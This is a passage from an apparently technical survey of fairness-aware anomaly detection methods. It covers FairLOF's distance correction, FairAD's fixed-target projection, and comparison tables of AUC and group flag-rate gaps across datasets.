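V is the share of the person's k neighbours who belong to a different group, and D is the share of the dataset that belongs to the person's own group. W grows with the difference between the largest group's share of the dataset and its share of the people ordinary LOF flags. If LOF flags the largest group too often, the correction lengthens distances. A similar correction applies to distances between people from different groups.

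Suppose the majority makes up 90 per cent of the data but only 60 per cent of LOF's flags, which gives W = 1.3, and let λ be 0.5. A minority member whose neighbours all belong to the majority has V = 1 and D = 0.1, so the distance shrinks by 6.5 per cent. For a majority member with only majority neighbours, V is 0 and the distance doesn't change. But if one of a majority member's five neighbours is from the minority, the distance shrinks by 11.7 per cent, because D is 0.9. Deepak P and Abraham included D to avoid overcorrecting for very small groups, but it makes the correction weakest for the groups that LOF is most likely to over-flag.

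FairLOF requires the group membership of everyone it scores, since V and D both depend on it. Shekhar and colleagues left FairLOF out of their experiments for this reason. Deepak P and Abraham note that a separate quota for each group is simpler when there is only one protected attribute, but they designed FairLOF for several at once. Nationality and ethnicity together can define more than 2,000 groups, and a quota system that flags a few hundred people would have no places for most groups.

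The tests of FairLOF used no outlier labels and judged detection quality only by how far its flags agreed with LOF's. On Adult, with four protected attributes, FairLOF replaced about 28 of LOF's 500 flags, which brought the mix of groups among the flags 34 per cent closer to the mix in the dataset. The improvement averaged 30 per cent over four datasets, or 12 per cent by a stricter measure that favours gains spread evenly over the attributes.

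Song and colleagues later tested LOF and FairLOF against labels. FairLOF had a smaller AUC gap on six of seven datasets, but both detectors had an average AUC of about 0.53. FairLOF ran out of memory on the eighth dataset, which has almost 300,000 records.

### Mapping every group to the same distribution

The most recent of these methods for tables is FairAD, from the 2025 conference paper *Fairness-Aware Anomaly Detection via Fair Projection*. (Wu and colleagues gave the same name to a different method in 2024.) FairAD replaces the adversary with a fixed target and, like Deep Fair SVDD, trains only on normal records.

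Normal records contain no information about how a detector will treat anomalies, so training on them cannot guarantee statistical parity or equal opportunity without further assumptions. It can guarantee at most an equal rate of false alarms across groups. To obtain equal opportunity, the paper assumes that the gap between the groups' flag rates among unseen anomalies is at most a small multiple of the gap among normal training records. A similar assumption about all unseen records, both normal and abnormal, leads to statistical parity.

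That last assumption fails when the share of anomalies differs between the groups. A perfect detector raises no false alarms in either group, so the gap in false alarm rates is 0. Its overall flag rates still differ by as much as the shares of anomalies do, and no multiple of 0 can bound that difference. The paper presents its experiments as support for the assumptions, but nearly all its test sets have the same share of anomalies in both groups, which is the easiest case.

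The main version, Im-FairAD, has an encoder h and a decoder g, and minimises:

Σₛ Sinkhorn(h(Xₛ), Z) + (β/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − g(h(xᵢ))‖²

Xₛ is the set of training records from group s, and Z is a sample from the target distribution, a bell curve centered on the origin with its tails cut off. The Sinkhorn distance is a version of the Wasserstein distance that is quick to compute. If every group's codes match the target distribution, they also match one another. The outlier score is the length of the code, ‖h(x)‖, so people whose codes are far from the origin get high scores. As in Deep Fair SVDD, the score depends only on the code, and the detector doesn't need to know a new person's group.

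The fixed target has two advantages over an adversary. Collapse no longer lowers the loss, because giving everyone the same code would match a spread-out target poorly. Each group also has its own term in the loss, so a group of 2,000 counts as much as a group of 8,000.

The reconstruction term keeps information about each person in the code, but it conflicts with the first term, as the lower bound derived earlier suggests. When the researchers raised β from 0.001 to 1,000, the gap between the groups' flag rates tended to grow.

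A second version, Ex-FairAD, maps all the data to the target together and adds a penalty on the Sinkhorn distance between the groups' outlier scores. The table shows results on data with a 4:1 majority in training. CFAD is the counterfactual method of Han and colleagues. The two-stage method first masks the data with FarconVAE, a variational autoencoder that separates information about S from the rest, and then runs deep SVDD on the result. The gap is the difference between the groups' flag rates in percentage points, averaged over all thresholds:

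| Method | COMPAS, AUC | COMPAS, gap | Adult, AUC | Adult, gap | Credit, AUC | Credit, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.602 | 30.2 | 0.610 | 17.3 | 0.548 | 7.0 |
| FarconVAE, then deep SVDD | 0.488 | 7.0 | 0.512 | 5.8 | 0.510 | 0.9 |
| Deep Fair SVDD | 0.611 | 11.0 | 0.602 | 4.1 | 0.567 | 5.8 |
| FairOD | 0.589 | 5.3 | 0.583 | 14.4 | 0.604 | 7.4 |
| CFAD | 0.609 | 17.4 | 0.603 | 30.4 | 0.572 | 5.8 |
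| Ex-FairAD | 0.664 | 7.4 | 0.696 | 1.8 | 0.639 | 1.6 |
| Im-FairAD | 0.666 | 5.4 | 0.693 | 1.7 | 0.651 | 1.3 |

Both versions of FairAD detected anomalies better than every other method on these datasets and had some of the smallest gaps. Im-FairAD's gaps changed little when the two groups were equal in size, while deep SVDD's gap on Adult fell from 17.3 points with the 4:1 majority to 7.4 with equal groups. The photographs of faces in CelebA were harder. With equal groups, Im-FairAD cut the gap there from 10.5 to 2.5 points, but its AUC was lower than deep SVDD's, at 0.581 compared with 0.628.

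When the researchers removed the fairness penalty from Ex-FairAD, its AUC rose. The higher AUCs on tabular data are therefore not evidence that fairness improves detection, and the advantage over deep SVDD must come from the rest of the design.

A method can also look fairer when its gap is averaged over all thresholds than it does at the threshold in use. The researchers calculated flag-rate ratios at a threshold that 10 per cent of the training scores exceed. Im-FairAD passed the 80% rule on Adult (0.84) and Credit (0.90) but failed it on COMPAS (0.68). Deep Fair SVDD had a ratio of 0.58 on COMPAS, the same as ordinary deep SVDD, even though its average gap was much smaller. In the original experiment, it had comfortably passed the 80% rule on COMPAS. The 2025 test used a stricter threshold and a version of the method rebuilt from its published pseudocode, and either could explain the difference.

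### Joint training compared with masking first

Two rows of the table above come closest to testing joint training directly. Both combine deep SVDD with masking, one in two stages and the other, Deep Fair SVDD, in a single model. The two-stage version was close to chance on all three datasets, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.51. Deep Fair SVDD had AUCs of 0.57 to 0.61, about the same as deep SVDD without masking.

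The pattern holds more widely in the same experiments. The researchers applied FarconVAE before LOF and deep SVDD on three datasets, with equal and unequal groups. Masking the data before detection lowered the AUC in 11 of these 12 comparisons. Together with ARL's results in the 2021 experiment, this is reasonable evidence that a detector's performance drops less when its own loss helps shape the embedding.

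The comparison is not conclusive, because the methods differ in more than when they train for fairness and detection. FarconVAE hides the group with a different technique from the adversary in Deep Fair SVDD, and it was designed for classification, where labels indicate what information to keep. The two-stage detector had smaller gaps between groups on COMPAS and Credit, but a nearly random ranking also tends to treat groups alike.

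The joint methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it equalises | Needs a new person's group? | Training records | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fair SVDD | Embedding, with an adversary | No | Normal only | AUC slightly lower on three of four datasets |
| DCFOD | Embedding, with an adversary | No | All | Average AUC no lower than without the adversary |
| FairOD | Average score | No | All | Little change in its own tests, mixed results elsewhere |
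| FairLOF | Distances between people | Yes | All, without training a model | About the same average AUC as LOF, near chance |
| Im-FairAD | Embedding, with a fixed target | No | Normal only | Better than deep SVDD on tables, worse on faces with equal groups |
| Ex-FairAD | Distribution of scores | No | Normal only | AUC lower than without the fairness penalty |

All of these methods require the group of each person in the training data. The requirement for normal records may be harder to meet, since an insurer that could pick out many honest claims would already have solved part of its problem.

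Whether the score depends only on the embedding seems to matter more than which of the two a method equalises. Im-FairAD equalises the embedding and Ex-FairAD equalises the score, and their results are nearly the same. In both, the score is a simple function of the embedding. When the score is a reconstruction error, a fair embedding is not enough, as Chang and colleagues found with DEFEND.

That finding bears on DECAF-GAD, the 2025 autoencoder for networks described earlier, which also relies on disentanglement. Its loss also includes a term for counterfactual fairness. This condition goes beyond the code, but it is only as good as the assumptions about how the attribute influences everything else in the data, including, in a social network, who a person's contacts would have been if the attribute were different. CFAD relies on similar assumptions, and in the table above it left gaps of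 17 points on COMPAS and 30 on Adult. Such gaps can occur under counterfactual fairness because treating each person like their counterfactual version does not require equal flag rates. An organisation that wants parity would have to set it as a separate requirement.

Critics of Deep Fair SVDD, including Shekhar and colleagues and the FairAD paper, object that adversarial training is unstable. The repeated runs only partly support this. On the 4:1 data, Deep Fair SVDD's AUC varied less over five runs than Im-FairAD's on all three datasets, with standard deviations of 0.001 to 0.011 compared with 0.018 to 0.029. But its fairness, measured by the flag-rate gap, varied more, with standard deviations of 2.0 to 3.7 points compared with less than 1 point for Im-FairAD. Someone who trained Deep Fair SVDD once on Adult, where the average gap was 4.1 points, could easily get a model with almost no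 gap or one with a gap of 8 points.
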